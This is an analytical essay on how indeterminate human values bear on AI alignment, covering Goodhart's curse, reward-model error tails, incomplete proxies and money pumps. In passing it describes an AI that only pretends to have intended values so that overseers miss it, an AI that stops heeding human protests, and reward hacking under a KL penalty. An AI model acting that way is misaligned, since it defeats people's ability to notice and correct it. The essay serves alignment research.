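*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best that humanity could achieve. This seems to contradict the claim that many outcomes are acceptable, but the paper's standard is much higher than avoiding disaster. It defines a *best feasible future* as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. On its scale, that future has a value of 1 and extinction has a value of 0. A *near-best* future, or "eutopia", has a value of at least 0.9, and a *mostly-great* future at least 0.5.

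They define these numbers through gambles. A future has a value of 0.5 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction. A future can therefore be wonderful without being "mostly great".

To show how, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live happily and freely, war and environmental destruction are over, and animals suffer very little. They then look for ways in which this future could still lose most of its potential value:

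- It may be too small. There are about 20 billion galaxies within reach, so if value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, even a perfect society spread across the Milky Way achieves a tiny fraction of what was possible.
- It may treat digital minds wrongly. Owning them might be a grave injustice, but giving them all votes might hand control to a fast-growing digital majority and lose whatever is distinctively valuable about human life.
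- It may contain a few bad things. Suppose value has a ceiling, and one happy solar system gets more than halfway there. If the view counts good and bad things separately and treats them symmetrically, one solar system's worth of bad things, scattered over billions of galaxies, costs more than half of the achievable value.

They also offer a simple model in which the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value is about 0.03, the 75th percentile is 0.034, and the 99.9th percentile is only about 0.48. One very low factor can ruin a future that does well on everything else, as Yudkowsky's examples suggest.

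But the model also supports Grace's distinction between missing components and small errors. If all five factors are at 0.95, the product is 0.77. The average is low because the model assumes that each factor is as likely to be terrible as excellent, as it might be if nobody were trying to influence the future.

The two positions are also compatible because Grace is talking about a region of values, while Moorhouse and MacAskill are talking about a range of futures. Almost no arrangement of bricks is a good house, yet builders with different tastes all build good houses. Similarly, very few futures might be near-best even if many slightly different sets of values would lead to one. The positions do conflict when Grace suggests that an AI with roughly human values might create a world about as good as the best possible utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill would reply that a modest error about population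 or digital minds could mean losing most of the achievable value.

Their definitions assume that values rank every pair of prospects. A footnote in *Better Futures*, the Forethought series that includes the essay, calls this "a very substantive assumption" and leaves highly incomplete rankings to further work. We can still apply the definitions to each admissible value function separately, but the answers may differ. In one illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the common-sense utopia a value of 0.8 on views that put a ceiling on value and 0.0001 on a view that doesn't. If someone's values leave both kinds of view open, it is unsettled whether the common-sense utopia is mostly great, though it is still determinately better than extinction.

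People who give this reply tend to overlook another way that indeterminacy affects the size of the target. The table uses the five outcomes from the constitution example, counts any score below 4 as a disaster, and varies how much the society's values leave open.

| Admissible weights on welfare | Acceptable at every weight | Acceptable at some weights | Disaster at every weight |
|---|---|---|---|
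| 0.45 only | Self-Rule, Stewardship with and without the cure | None | Comfortable captivity, Ruin |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Self-Rule, Stewardship with and without the cure | Comfortable captivity | Ruin |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | Self-Rule | Stewardship with and without the cure, Comfortable captivity | Ruin |

As the range widens, fewer outcomes are determinately disastrous and fewer are determinately acceptable. The target therefore grows if it includes every outcome that isn't determinately disastrous, but shrinks if it includes only those that are determinately acceptable. A mathematical result on incomplete rankings shows that tolerance for error grows with the number of ideal states, but this too depends on what counts as hitting the target. Someone who says that indeterminate values permit many outcomes has to decide whether Comfortable captivity is one of them.

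### The size of a target and the chance of hitting it

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an island. A small island is harder to find by accident, but a crew with good navigation can still reach it. They therefore deny that the rarity of near-best futures makes reaching one unlikely. By the same reasoning, a crew that navigates badly can miss a large island, so having many acceptable outcomes doesn't make reaching one likely.

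Suppose a thousand plans differ only in how much of the world's resources they give to machines, in equal steps from almost nothing to everything. If people accept any plan that gives machines no more than a fifth, then 20% of the plans are acceptable. A system that ignores human values and picks a plan at random has a 20% chance of picking an acceptable one.

Now suppose the system draws several plans at random, allowing repeats, and carries out the one its objective scores highest. If the objective favors plans that give machines more, the system chooses an acceptable plan only when every plan it draws is acceptable, but if the objective favors plans that give them less, drawing one acceptable plan is enough.

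| Plans examined | Chance of success if it prefers more for machines | Chance of success if it prefers less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 49% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 89% |

The share of acceptable plans is the same throughout, but it equals the chance of success only when the system examines a single plan. Increasing that share helps less than one might hope. If 80% of plans were acceptable, a system that examined ten and chose the one that gave machines the most would succeed only about 11% of the time. Examining more plans would lower its chance of success further.

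The same arithmetic applies when an outcome has to meet several requirements at once. Suppose that, under a society's values, a good outcome requires ten separate things, such as enough food, personal freedom and a say in government, and each has an independent 80% chance of turning out well. The chance that all ten turn out well is 0.8¹⁰, again about 11%. For an overall chance of 80%, each would need a chance of about 98%.

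Indeterminacy raises the chance to 33% if the society's values don't settle five of the ten requirements, so that either answer is acceptable on those five. The requirements may also not be independent. If all ten depend on whether people can still correct the system, they could be met or missed together, and the overall chance could be as high as 80%.

The reply therefore succeeds only if the system's search does not lean toward the unacceptable part of the range. An objective can make the search lean that way even if harming people is not part of the objective. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two people will probably come into conflict if their projects need the same limited energy. If most objectives that training might produce would similarly put the system in competition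 with people for resources, it would be little comfort that human values tolerate many outcomes.

The reply is also stronger if the system doesn't search very hard. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of "if this, then that" rules and would have no tendency to look for strange new ways to get a tidy house. She argued in 2022 that businesses might prefer systems more like this robot if stronger optimizers proved hard to control. Developers could also limit the search, for instance with a *quantilizer*, which picks at random among the better-scoring options instead of taking the best.

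A system that does search hard needs an objective that stays close to some admissible value function on everything it can reach, including things nobody has seen before. Otherwise, people need to notice the difference and correct it before the system's choices become permanent. Grace's hopeful scenarios seem most plausible where AIs gain influence slowly enough for that. A system that only pretends to have the intended values would defeat this safeguard too, because people wouldn't notice the difference until it was too late.

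## What selection does when several value functions are admissible

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the chosen option is usually worth less than its score. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*, and it occurs even if the scores are right on average. The standard result assumes that each option has one true value, but most of it also holds when values leave many complete rankings admissible.

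### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider three projects whose true values are all zero. An analyst estimates each one with a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. An executive who picks the project with the highest estimate therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With thirty projects, the expected disappointment is about 2.

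The general proof is short. Let *v* be the true value of an option and *U* its estimate, and suppose that the errors average zero for every option. Call the chosen option *x* and the truly best one *y*. Then:

average *U*(*x*) ≥ average *U*(*y*) = *v*(*y*) ≥ average *v*(*x*)

The first step holds because *x* has the highest estimate every time, the second because the estimates are unbiased, and the last because nothing is better than *y*. The first step is strict if errors sometimes make another option look better than *y*.

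The curse weakens when the options really do differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the paper, put the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and the executive then picks the best project 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. (A simulation error had made the original paper's disappointment figures much lower.)

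The curse can also change which option someone ought to pick. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes nine boxes that each hold 45 gold coins. The label on each box gives this number plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. A tenth box holds 50 coins and is labeled accurately. In the commenter's trial, one of the nine other labels read 60, so anyone who trusted the labels would have taken that box and gotten 45 coins instead of 50.

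Smith and Winkler correct for this by combining each estimate with a prior expectation, using Bayes' rule. This lowers high estimates, most of all where the errors are large. Someone who knew how the labels worked would distrust the 60 and take the box with 50.

### Goodhart's curse

Yudkowsky coined the term *Goodhart's curse* for the same effect when the system optimizes a proxy for human values. The errors then include mistakes in defining the objective as well as in measuring it. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, stresses that the effect can occur without any ill will in the system. The system searches for options with high scores. An option can score highly because it is good or because the proxy overrates it, and a wider search finds more options of both kinds.

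Selection also favors options with unreliable scores. In Arbital's example, five actions are each worth 10, and the system's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 2. Five others are each worth −20, and the estimates of those have a standard deviation of 100. The system picks one of the bad actions about nine times in ten.

This gives some support to the claim that optimization moves toward the unsettled region. Where people's values conflict, they may give a system conflicting examples, and its learned scores could vary more there than elsewhere. Experiments on disagreement between reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score a system's outputs, can test this. If the scores do vary more, a system that picks the option with the highest score will favor unsettled options simply because it scores them less reliably.

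Smith and Winkler's remedy is harder to apply to this problem. It requires a correct prior and a correct estimate of how large the errors are, but according to Arbital, a wide enough search will find the options for which these are wrong.

An AI could instead treat human values as uncertain and avoid options that might be bad. But suppose its programmers have defined human values as whatever human brains most want. The AI is careful at first because it knows little about brains. After studying them, it becomes certain that people should have heroin, and it stops treating their protests as evidence. Arbital adds that an AI that stays uncertain because it can learn nothing about human values has no reason to respond to protests either. Indeterminate values raise this second problem because no observation can reveal a ranking that doesn't exist. But observation can still reveal which options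 people's values do rank, and a protest may be evidence about those.

### The curse without a true objective

The proof does not require *v* to be the one true value function. Suppose the proxy equals an admissible function plus an unbiased error, meaning that the options the function scores at 5 have an average proxy score of 5, and so on at every level. Suppose also that the errors are independent across options. The chosen option is then worth less by that function than its proxy score. If this holds for every admissible function, the option falls short of its proxy score on all of them, so the optimizer's curse still applies without a single true objective.

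The condition is stricter than it looks, because Plain Stewardship scored 4.6 at one end of the society's admissible range of weights and 5.4 at the other, and a proxy's average score for it can't equal both. To be unbiased for both value functions, a proxy has to overrate some options and underrate others so that the errors cancel.

Such proxies exist. Suppose that two admissible functions are normally distributed across the available options, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is 0.9. Adding the two scores and dividing by 1.9 gives a proxy that is unbiased for each function. An option with a proxy score of 5 is then worth only 4.75 on average under each function.

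Yet the choice is hard to fault, because any option that scored higher on both functions would also have a higher sum, and the system would have chosen it instead. A proxy can overstate the value of its top-ranked option and still rank the options acceptably.

If the proxy matches an admissible value function, no alternative can be determinately better than the system's choice, but random error removes this guarantee. For example, at a weight of 0.5, Stewardship scores 5.0 and Stewardship with the cure scores 5.1. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the system chooses the version without the cure about 24% of the time, even though the cure is an improvement at every admissible weight.

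We can therefore think of a proxy as an admissible function plus an error. When the system's choice depends on which admissible function it has, the dissolving argument holds, and the system hasn't chosen wrongly. But when the choice depends on the error, the system can make a determinate mistake, which the argument doesn't rule out. Much of the dispute depends on the size and distribution of these errors.

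### Two functions with a correlation of 0.9

This example uses the same two functions as before and a proxy with no error. The system draws *n* options at random and picks the one that scores highest on the first function. That option's expected score on the second function is 0.9 times its expected score on the first.

| Options examined | Expected score on the first function | Expected score on the second | Gap before rounding |
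|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 0.49 |

The gap more than triples as the search widens, so optimization does increase disagreement, and the worsening argument is correct on that point. But the chosen option's score on the second function rises too. A score of 4.38 puts it above all but about six in a million options on that function. The chance that the chosen option scores below average on the second function is just under 2% when the system examines ten options, and less than one in a million when it examines a thousand.

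Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern "benign". They prove that if the goal varies more than the error, then as selection on a normally distributed proxy becomes stricter, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options falls to zero while the goal keeps rising. In the example, the correlation is only about 0.54 among the top 1% of options. Which of these options is best often differs between the two functions, but nearly all of them score highly on both.

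Adding error to the proxy can make the system's choice determinately wrong. Suppose the proxy is the first function plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of a million options by this proxy has an expected proxy score of 5.44, but its expected scores on the two functions are only 4.35 and 3.91. About four other options in the million beat those scores on both functions, so the choice is determinately wrong. It is still excellent by either standard, and far from catastrophic.

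All of this assumes that the relationship between the two functions stays the same among extreme options. Suppose instead that one option in ten thousand is strange, scoring 10 on the first function and −10 on the second. The overall correlation falls only from 0.90 to 0.88. A search of ten options almost never includes a strange one, a search of a thousand includes one about 10% of the time, and a search of a million almost certainly does. When the search includes a strange option, the system will choose it.

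This is the situation in Alexander's picture of diverging train lines. If the first function is admissible, nothing is determinately better than the strange option, but it may be a disaster by the second. An admissible proxy therefore rules out determinate mistakes without ruling out outcomes that some admissible functions condemn. (Choosing the option with the highest worst admissible score would avoid this one.)

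### Errors with heavy tails

When a proxy contains error, whether selection still works depends on the error's *tail*, which is how quickly very large errors become rare. Suppose half of all options are good (worth 1) and half are bad (worth 0), and each option's score is its value plus an independent error. An option that scores 20 is then either good with an error of 19 or bad with an error of 20.

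If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 19 is about 300 million times as likely as one of 20, so the option is almost certainly good. If they follow a power law in which likelihood falls with the fourth power of the error, an error of 19 is only 1.23 times as likely as one of 20. The Laplace distribution is in between, with each extra point of error reducing the likelihood by the same factor, here about 2.7.

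| Score | Chance the option is good, normal error | Laplace error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 71% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that these patterns hold generally when value is bounded and the error is independent of it. As a system examines more options, the value of its choice approaches the maximum if the error is normally distributed, and rises to a plateau if the error follows a Laplace distribution. If the error is heavy-tailed, as in a power law, the value eventually returns to the average of the unselected options.

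El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already found this rise and fall for a bounded goal with power-law error. By their rough rule, if the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, narrowing the choice beyond roughly the top half of the options can be counterproductive, and safely choosing from the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. With two normal functions, taking one option in a million was not counterproductive even at a correlation of 0.9.

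Training can run into a similar problem. Developers often train a language model to earn a high reward while penalizing its *KL divergence* from the original model, a measure of how much the two models' output probabilities differ. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail if the reward is heavy-tailed. A model can behave normally almost all the time but very rarely produce an output with an enormous reward. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high, with almost no penalty, even though its outputs are no more useful on average than the original model's.

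Kwa and colleagues also study selection by a minimum score, without the penalty. If the error is independent of true value, heavy-tailed, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, then as the minimum rises, the expected true value after selection approaches the average without selection. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit.

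If a heavy-tailed error is independent of every admissible function, the gain from selection vanishes on all of them. The loss would be the same with a single true objective, so indeterminacy neither causes nor prevents it. How bad the result is depends on what an average option is like. An average answer from a chatbot is usually harmless, but a plan drawn at random from everything a powerful system could do might kill everyone.

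### When bad options have larger errors

Selection can do worse than a random draw only if the error depends on the option's value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors have zero mean and the same variance at every level of the goal, but heavier tails for worse options. In this case, stricter selection makes the expected value of the goal fall without limit.

Even normal errors can do harm if they are larger for bad options. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyze a system that generates *n* answers and returns the one a reward model scores highest. Suppose the scores of correct answers have a higher mean (μ) but a smaller standard deviation (σ) than those of wrong answers. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one when *n* is roughly:

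exp[(μ_correct − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_correct)²)]

If correct answers score 2 points higher on average, with standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, this happens at about 3,000 answers. Generating more answers helps at first, but eventually the system almost always returns a wrong one.

Gui and colleagues prove a related result for values on a continuous scale. If the error is normally distributed and its variance is greatest at one level of value, extreme selection leads to options at that level, even if it is below average.

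When values are indeterminate, the effect of strong selection on a proxy depends on where the proxy's errors are largest. If they are largest for outcomes that are terrible by every admissible function, selection can lead to a determinate catastrophe. If they are largest for outcomes whose value is unsettled, selection leads to those outcomes instead, and they may be good by some admissible functions and bad by others. So even if the proxy's scores are least reliable on unsettled questions, that alone doesn't make the result a determinate catastrophe.

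### What is known about real reward errors

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores were approximately normally distributed. A search for token sequences with extreme rewards found only modest rewards. This suggests that the model's errors are light-tailed too, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs.

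Light-tailed errors aren't enough for safety, however. Kwa and colleagues note that true quality declined in earlier experiments as training pushed the reward higher. This shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, so they suspect the errors aren't independent. In one of their examples, the error is normally distributed and unbiased at every level of value, but only middling options have any error. Strict selection still erases the whole gain.

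More recent tests have found few failures. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, using tasks with checkable answers and 32 responses to each prompt. Declines caused by extreme scores were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, none of four reward models showed a clear decline when given both question and answer. When one of them was given only the answers to one set of problems, its accuracy was highest with 4 answers to choose from and about 6 percentage points lower with 256.

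A test like this can miss a problem that appears only in a larger search. Gui and colleagues show that a defect confined to the top thousandth of scores has little effect until a system examines about a thousand options. In one of their simulations, an error with a power-law tail caused no decline within 512 options, although the theory implies that a decline must eventually occur.

Errors may also grow once a system starts to change the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 simple recommendation algorithms and ranked them by a measure of user satisfaction that had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction but underestimated how addictive the content was. The top-ranked algorithm scored 986 on true satisfaction, while the best available scored 56,539. The errors appeared to be heavy-tailed, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that such a simple model isn't compelling evidence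 about real systems.

Researchers can detect these failures in mathematics and code because they know which answers are correct. Where human values don't determine which option is better, researchers have no correct answer to compare with a system's choice. They could still test the proxy on pairs where human values do determine the better option, such as Stewardship with and without the cure, and check whether it ever ranks the worse one higher.

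## What goes wrong when value is only a partial ordering

Every value function so far has given each option a number. Human values may rank only some pairs of outcomes. Mathematicians call such a ranking a *partial ordering*. "Determinately better" is an example, since it leaves Stewardship and Self-Rule unranked. Some theorems about failing proxies apply only when every option has a number, but others require just a few comparisons, which human values may well settle.

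### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that omit part of what people care about. In its example, the designers of a recommendation system care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Community well-being is very hard to measure, and diversity isn't easy either, so the designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement.

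Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero. The best balance is then 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes the sum of revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or well-being, for a total of about 14.1. If the site began with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, the system has raised the sum it maximizes from 6 to about 14.1 but made things worse overall, because the total across all four attributes has fallen from 18 to about 14.1.

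Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a similar result for any proxy that ignores at least one attribute and always increases with the attributes it tracks. If the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If the system stopped while community well-being was still above its minimum, it would not have reached its highest score, because it could give up a little well-being and use the freed attention to raise revenue.

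This proof depends only on the proxy and the limit on resources, not on what people value, so it holds even if human values are completely indeterminate. For the same reason, it can't show that the result is bad. People might not mind losing the omitted attributes, or they might gain more from the others than they lose.

### How much ranking a loss requires

To show that the result is bad, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition: for any level of value, the states that reach it within the resource limit, ignoring any minimum on the attributes, must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough up or down must lead to a state that either exceeds the resource limit or falls below that level of value. They prove that this condition holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can cause unlimited damage, provided that the omitted attributes can fall low enough.

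The philosopher Sven Neth calls this condition *Compactness*, and his *Against Proxy Optimization* criticizes it as too weak in one way and too strong in another. His example has two features, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). Neither can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If value is the sum of the two, Compactness holds. A system that maximizes happiness alone ends with 4.25 happiness and no beauty. This is a loss for a world that started with 3 of each, but a small gain for one that started with 2 of each. Compactness is too weak to guarantee a loss because beauty can't fall below zero, which may limit the damage.

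Compactness is too strong because it excludes every value function with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth compresses the sums of happiness and beauty into a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the order of any two states. Compactness fails on this new scale, but maximizing happiness still leads to the same inferior corner. The condition therefore depends on the numerical scale as well as the ranking, which makes it hard to apply to values that may not have a scale.

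He proposes two conditions that need less:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state that is best overall, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today's.

If Minimal Balance holds, optimizing the proxy doesn't lead to the best state. If Actual Balance holds, it eventually leads to something worse than doing nothing. Neth points out that Actual Balance requires only a partial ordering of states. It is enough that people prefer the present to every world without beauty that the system could bring about, even if they don't know how to trade happiness against beauty in general.

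We can check this with indeterminate weights. Suppose the admissible weight on happiness ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, with the rest on beauty.

| State | Happiness | Beauty | Value at a weight of 0.3 | Value at a weight of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer start | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Poorer start | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Final state | 4.25 | 0 | 1.27 | 2.97 |

From the richer start, the system makes the world determinately worse, even though there is no single true objective. From the poorer start, it is unsettled whether the world has improved. If the admissible range were 0.2 to 0.8, the final state would score 3.40 at the upper end, and it would be unsettled whether the world had become worse even from the richer start. So a proxy can fail even when values are incomplete, but the more incomplete they are, the fewer failures are determinate.

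Minimal Balance is less useful when values are incomplete, because there may be no state that is best at every admissible weight. We could apply the condition to each weight separately, but then it might not identify a mistake. For example, if three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two features, the third isn't best at any weight from 0.3 to 0.7, but neither of the others beats it at all of those weights. Actual Balance avoids this problem by comparing every outcome with the present state.

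An ordering also doesn't measure how much has been lost. In the table, the loss from the richer start is 1.73 at one end of the range and 0.03 at the other. Compactness could support a conclusion about unlimited damage, whereas Actual Balance shows only that the final state is worse, which is a much weaker conclusion than catastrophe.

It also concerns only the final state. Neth notes that these results don't show how quickly the loss happens, and suggests stopping the system once things start to get worse. He concedes that people may have trouble telling when that is.

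Incomplete values make the decline even harder to detect. Suppose the system starts with 3 of each feature, raises happiness as far as it can without reducing beauty, and then trades beauty away. Compared with the start, the world is determinately better until beauty falls to about 2.67, and determinately worse only once beauty is below about 0.1. For nearly the whole decline, it is neither. A monitor that compared each state with the one just before would detect the problem much earlier, because every further step is determinately worse once beauty falls below about 2.58.

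### Proxies that leave nothing out

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that making the proxy track everything people care about may not be enough. They consider proxies that increase with every attribute people value but trade the attributes off differently than people do. Optimizing such a proxy leads to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of feasible states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. They prove that for any point on the frontier, some proxy of this kind ranks it above every other feasible state. Optimizing such a proxy can therefore push human value down to a given level if and only if some point on the frontier is that bad.

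They imagine an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. It can buy better ingredients and serve fewer meals, or buy cheaper ingredients and serve more. A proxy objective can reward both meals and satisfaction and still lead the AI to serve as many meals as possible with no regard for satisfaction.

How this applies to indeterminate values depends on how many trade-offs they allow. If every trade-off between the attributes were admissible, no point on the frontier would be determinately worse than any other state, since some admissible function would rank it first. The dissolving argument would then succeed for any proxy that tracks all the attributes. But human values usually exclude some trade-offs. In the example of happiness and beauty, if the admissible weights on happiness run from 0.3 to 0.7, the best states range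 from (2.58, 3.81) to (3.81, 2.58). A proxy that puts 0.95 on happiness and 0.05 on beauty leads to (4.25, 0), the same state as a proxy that ignores beauty.

A smaller error does much less harm. A weight of 0.75 on happiness leads to (3.91, 2.32), which is determinately worse than (3.81, 2.58), but by less than 0.16 at every admissible weight. This supports the reply that an AI can do well without matching anyone's exact values. More generally, a proxy that tracks every attribute can lead to a determinate catastrophe only if some point on the frontier is a disaster on all the admissible functions, such as a state with plenty of one good and almost none of another that everyone needs.

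Cross and colleagues also ask how many mistakes a proxy can contain before it becomes dangerous. They compare a system's scores with human ones in a world with finitely many states, each scored between 0 and 1. If people don't rate any state as perfect, one wrong score can be enough. In their example, a system controls two railway switches and scores the three safe settings correctly, but it scores the setting that causes a collision as 1.0 instead of 0, so it will cause the collision.

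Perfect states provide some tolerance for errors in the proxy. If people use at least three different scores, a proxy must misjudge every perfect state and at least one other state to guarantee the worst outcome however the system breaks ties. If 200 of 1,000 states are perfect, that takes at least 201 errors. But suppose a proxy's only mistake is to give a terrible state a score of 1.0, the same as the perfect states. The theorem doesn't count this proxy as catastrophic because the system might choose a perfect state, depending on how it breaks the tie.

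Indeterminate values make more states perfect by some admissible function, but whether this increases the tolerance depends on how people test the proxy. Suppose there are two admissible functions, and each gives 200 states a perfect score. They share 50 of these states, and each gives a score of 0 to the other's remaining 150. They give every other state the same score. If testers object only to scores that neither function gives, a proxy can score all 300 disputed states at 0 without any objection. It then needs errors on only the 50 shared states and one terrible state to lead to an outcome that is worst by both functions, so the number of errors required falls from 201 to 51. It would stay at 201 if testers required the whole proxy to match a single admissible function.

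In a continuous world, no accuracy test of this kind rules out catastrophe. Cross and colleagues construct a proxy that stays close to human values almost everywhere but has a narrow spike at the worst state. They can make the spike narrow enough for the proxy to pass any test that allows a small chance of a large error. The 2ε bound doesn't help, because it requires the proxy to be close to human values on every option. If all admissible value functions share a worst state, a spike there produces a determinate catastrophe, however much they disagree elsewhere.

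These theorems all show that dangerous proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that the theorems don't show how likely training is to produce one. The researchers describe the proxy with the spike as not particularly natural, and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strong test to be well aligned. Estimating the danger would require a probability distribution over the value functions that training produces. A preference for simple functions doesn't determine this distribution, because what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the functions. So the theorems are good evidence that passing an accuracy test doesn't guarantee safety, but weak evidence that a disaster is likely.

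### How acceptable steps add up to a loss

Even without a bad proxy, a society that blocks only determinately worse changes can end up worse off after a series of permitted changes, as it did when it lost the cure for the common cold. The loss can also be much larger. Suppose the society cares about two values, and the admissible weight on the first is between 0.3 and 0.7. It starts at (10, 10), moves to (17, 5), and then moves to (9, 9). Neither move is determinately worse, but the society ends with less of both values than it had at the start.

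| State | Score at a weight of 0.3 | Score at a weight of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 10 | 10 |
| (17, 5) | 8.6 | 13.4 |
| (9, 9) | 9 | 9 |

The first step is an improvement at a weight of 0.7 and the second is an improvement at a weight of 0.3, so neither step makes things determinately worse. But after both steps, the society has less of both values.

This cycle can repeat. From (9, 9), the society can go through (16, 4) to (8, 8), and after six rounds it reaches (4, 4). A seventh round, through (9, 0), takes it to (3, 3). If any score below 4 is a disaster, the society has reached a determinate catastrophe through fourteen changes that its rule allowed.

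How much the society can lose in each round depends on how wide its range of admissible weights is. If the weights ran only from 0.45 to 0.55, (17, 5) would beat (10, 10) at every weight, so the society would refuse to move from (17, 5) to (9, 9). It could still lose a little by moving from (10, 10) to (16, 4) and then to (9.5, 9.5). With a single admissible weight, it could lose nothing, because it would refuse any step that lowered its score.

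The two accounts of indeterminacy explain the loss differently. If "better" is vague, the first step is a mistake at any weight below about 0.42, and the second is a mistake at any weight above about 0.33. At every admissible weight, at least one step is a mistake, so the society determinately made a mistake, although neither step is determinately a mistake. If the options are incomparable, the society is worse off even though it may have made no mistake at either step.

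A monitor that compared each state only with the previous one would miss this loss, though that comparison worked well when the system was trading away beauty. Comparing with the starting state catches the loss as soon as someone proposes (9, 9). To catch both kinds of loss early, the monitor has to compare each new state with all the earlier ones.

### Money pumps

The drift from (10, 10) to (9, 9) is an example of a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves someone paying for what she could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses such trades to argue that rational preferences must be *complete*, meaning that for any two options, a rational person prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If a capable AI also had to have complete preferences, it couldn't share the gaps in human values, and something other than those values would have to fill them.

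In the simplest version, which comes from Ruth Chang, a woman has A and has no preference between A and B. She can swap A for B, and then B for a slightly worse version of A. Her preferences allow each swap, but if she makes both, she ends up with a worse version of what she started with.

She doesn't have to make the second swap. If she stops at B, whoever offered the trades has only exchanged B for A. Gustafsson accepts this, but argues that the first swap is already irrational. If a series of choices is irrational and the person's preferences aren't at fault, he reasons, at least one of the choices must be irrational. It can't be the second, because A is no longer available by then and she doesn't prefer B to the worse version of A, so it must be the first. Whether that choice was rational can't depend on what she does later, so it was irrational even if she keeps B. Gustafsson concludes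 that she should have refused the first swap as a precaution. He then describes variations of the pump in which even this precaution doesn't protect her.

Gustafsson also discusses a proposed counterexample from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. An agent who is undecided between two complete rankings makes two swaps. Each swap is an improvement on one ranking, but together they are a loss on both. Rabinowicz takes this to show that a series of choices can be irrational even when no single choice in it is. Gustafsson replies that a rule against the whole series is useless if it never requires the agent to refuse any particular swap.

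### Remembering what was turned down

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes that an agent who has turned down an option should never later choose anything it considers worse than that option. Under this rule, a society that left (10, 10) for (17, 5) would refuse (9, 9), so the cycle could not begin. It could still move to (17, 5), whereas Gustafsson's precaution would forbid that move whenever (9, 9) might be on offer later.

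Thornley argues that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, given three assumptions. The agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), it knows in advance which choices it will face, and it can predict what it will do at each of them. Such an agent gives up an option only if the path ahead leads to at least one outcome that isn't worse than that option, so the policy always leaves it something to choose. The policy also never makes the agent choose an outcome it considers worse than one the policy has ruled out. If an outcome is ruled out because it is worse than an option the agent gave up, then by transitivity anything worse than that outcome is ruled out too.

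Gustafsson objects that the rejected option is a sunk cost, so once (10, 10) is out of reach, only the remaining options should matter. This is a good objection when attention to the past makes people act against what they now prefer, such as when they finish a bad meal because they paid for it. But the society has no preference between (17, 5) and (9, 9), so it doesn't act against any current preference by choosing between them based on its history. If an agent may use its history in this way, the money pump gives it no reason to complete its preferences.

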